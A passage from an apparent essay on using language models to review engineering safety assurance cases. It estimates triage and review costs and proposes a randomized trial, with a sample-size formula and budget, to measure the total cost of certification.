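It would be safer to limit the LLM's first pass to problems of form, which the author could fix before anyone else read the draft. Early drafts of the collider case used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same transfer of information, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the differences were intentional. The team had to agree on a set of terms and rework the argument. Viger and colleagues suggest that LLMs could find such inconsistencies. An author can judge most of these findings in seconds, and fixing the problems early spares several reviewers the same confusion, so this is probably the most reliable way to save time. The reviewers wouldn't need to see the model's list, so it couldn't narrow their search.

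Repeating the review after each change spreads the set-up work over many runs, but the team must triage the findings every time. Suppose each run on the collider case produced 97 findings and the team triaged them all from scratch. Ten changes would take 30 person-days. If the team instead kept a log of its decisions, 80 of the findings in each run might be repeats that an engineer could dismiss in a minute each. The other 17 would take 15 minutes each, so a run would take about 5.6 hours and ten changes would take seven person-days. Good records therefore matter more here than a small improvement in the model, provided someone reopens old decisions when a change affects the reasons behind them.

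The team could also limit each review to the parts of the case that the change affects. In Viger's proposed method, an engineer gives the model some background and describes the update. The model then lists the affected nodes with its reasons, and the engineer updates the argument by hand. This would shorten the review, but if the model leaves out a critical node, that node may go unreviewed.

Whether repeated review saves effort depends on what the team would otherwise do. If two engineers would spend a day each rereading the affected branch after every update, a model that halved that work would save eight hours, more than the 5.6 hours of triage. If the team would normally approve a small update without rereading anything, the model saves no review time, and only the flaws it finds can justify running it.

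### A trial that would supply the missing numbers

Graydon and Lehman argue that researchers need to measure the performance of the complete system, including the people who supervise the model, and they list the total cost of certification among the open questions. To do this, a trial would have to measure every term in the cost formula on the same work.

A trial could have twenty safety engineers each review and repair two assurance cases of about 100 nodes, one with a current model and one without. Random assignment would decide which case they reviewed with the model and which they reviewed first. The cases should be unpublished, so that the model can't have learned them in training, and the engineers should work on copies that no real project relies on. For the case they reviewed without the model, the engineers would get a checklist of common defeaters, because a model that does no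 better than a checklist isn't worth the time it takes to triage its findings. For the other case, half of the engineers would see the model's findings before their own review and half afterwards.

Experts not otherwise involved in the trial would plant about 20 flaws in each case and rate how serious they are. Some should be visible in the argument, such as a claim with no support. Others should be detectable only by checking the supporting documents, such as a brake test on dry rails cited for a claim about wet ones, or a hazard that appears in an incident report but not in the case. If every flaw were visible in the text, the trial would favour the model because it would not test the knowledge of the system that reviewers most often need. Engineers and the model will also report flaws that nobody planted, so a panel should judge these without knowing who or what found them.

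Software would log active working time on each step: preparing material for the model, reading the case, triaging each finding, asking experts and making repairs. The log has to include time spent on rejected findings and the experts' own time.

To compare costs at equal quality, the researchers could set a standard in advance, such as finding 80% of the serious planted flaws. If an engineer's review fell short, another engineer would continue it under the same conditions until it met the standard, and the researchers would add that person's time to the total. The cost of a quick review that missed too many serious flaws would then include the work needed to find them.

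Twenty engineers would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. For a trial in which each person works both ways, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is approximately:

*n* = (2.8 × *σ* / *δ*)²

Here *δ* is the average time difference the researchers want to detect, and *σ* is the standard deviation of that difference across engineers. If we assume *σ* is 30%, detecting a 20% difference takes about 18 engineers, and detecting a 5% difference takes about 280.

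Independent assessors would then review the repaired cases without knowing which ones had involved the model. They would log their reading time and their questions, and the engineers would log their time spent replying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that assessors obtain a precise definition of the safety property, models of the system and its environment, the period for which the case is valid, and the hazard analysis behind it. The researchers should supply these for every case. Otherwise, the assessors will spend their time asking for missing documents, and the effect of the LLM will be hard to see.

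Expensive redesigns are rare, so a short assessment is unlikely to reveal one. Companies would have to track them on real projects, without planted flaws, by recording which of an assessor's questions led to changes and how long the changes took. A group of companies could still randomly assign projects to use the model or not, if they all agreed to do so.

If each engineer spent three days on each case and an assessor spent one day on each of the 40 results, the trial would take 160 person-days, plus the time to prepare the cases and judge the findings. At $1,500 a day, the 160 person-days would cost $240,000. If LLM review saved 1.5 days per case, the industry would have to use it on about 107 cases to recover that cost, so a regulator or an industry group is a more likely sponsor than a single company.
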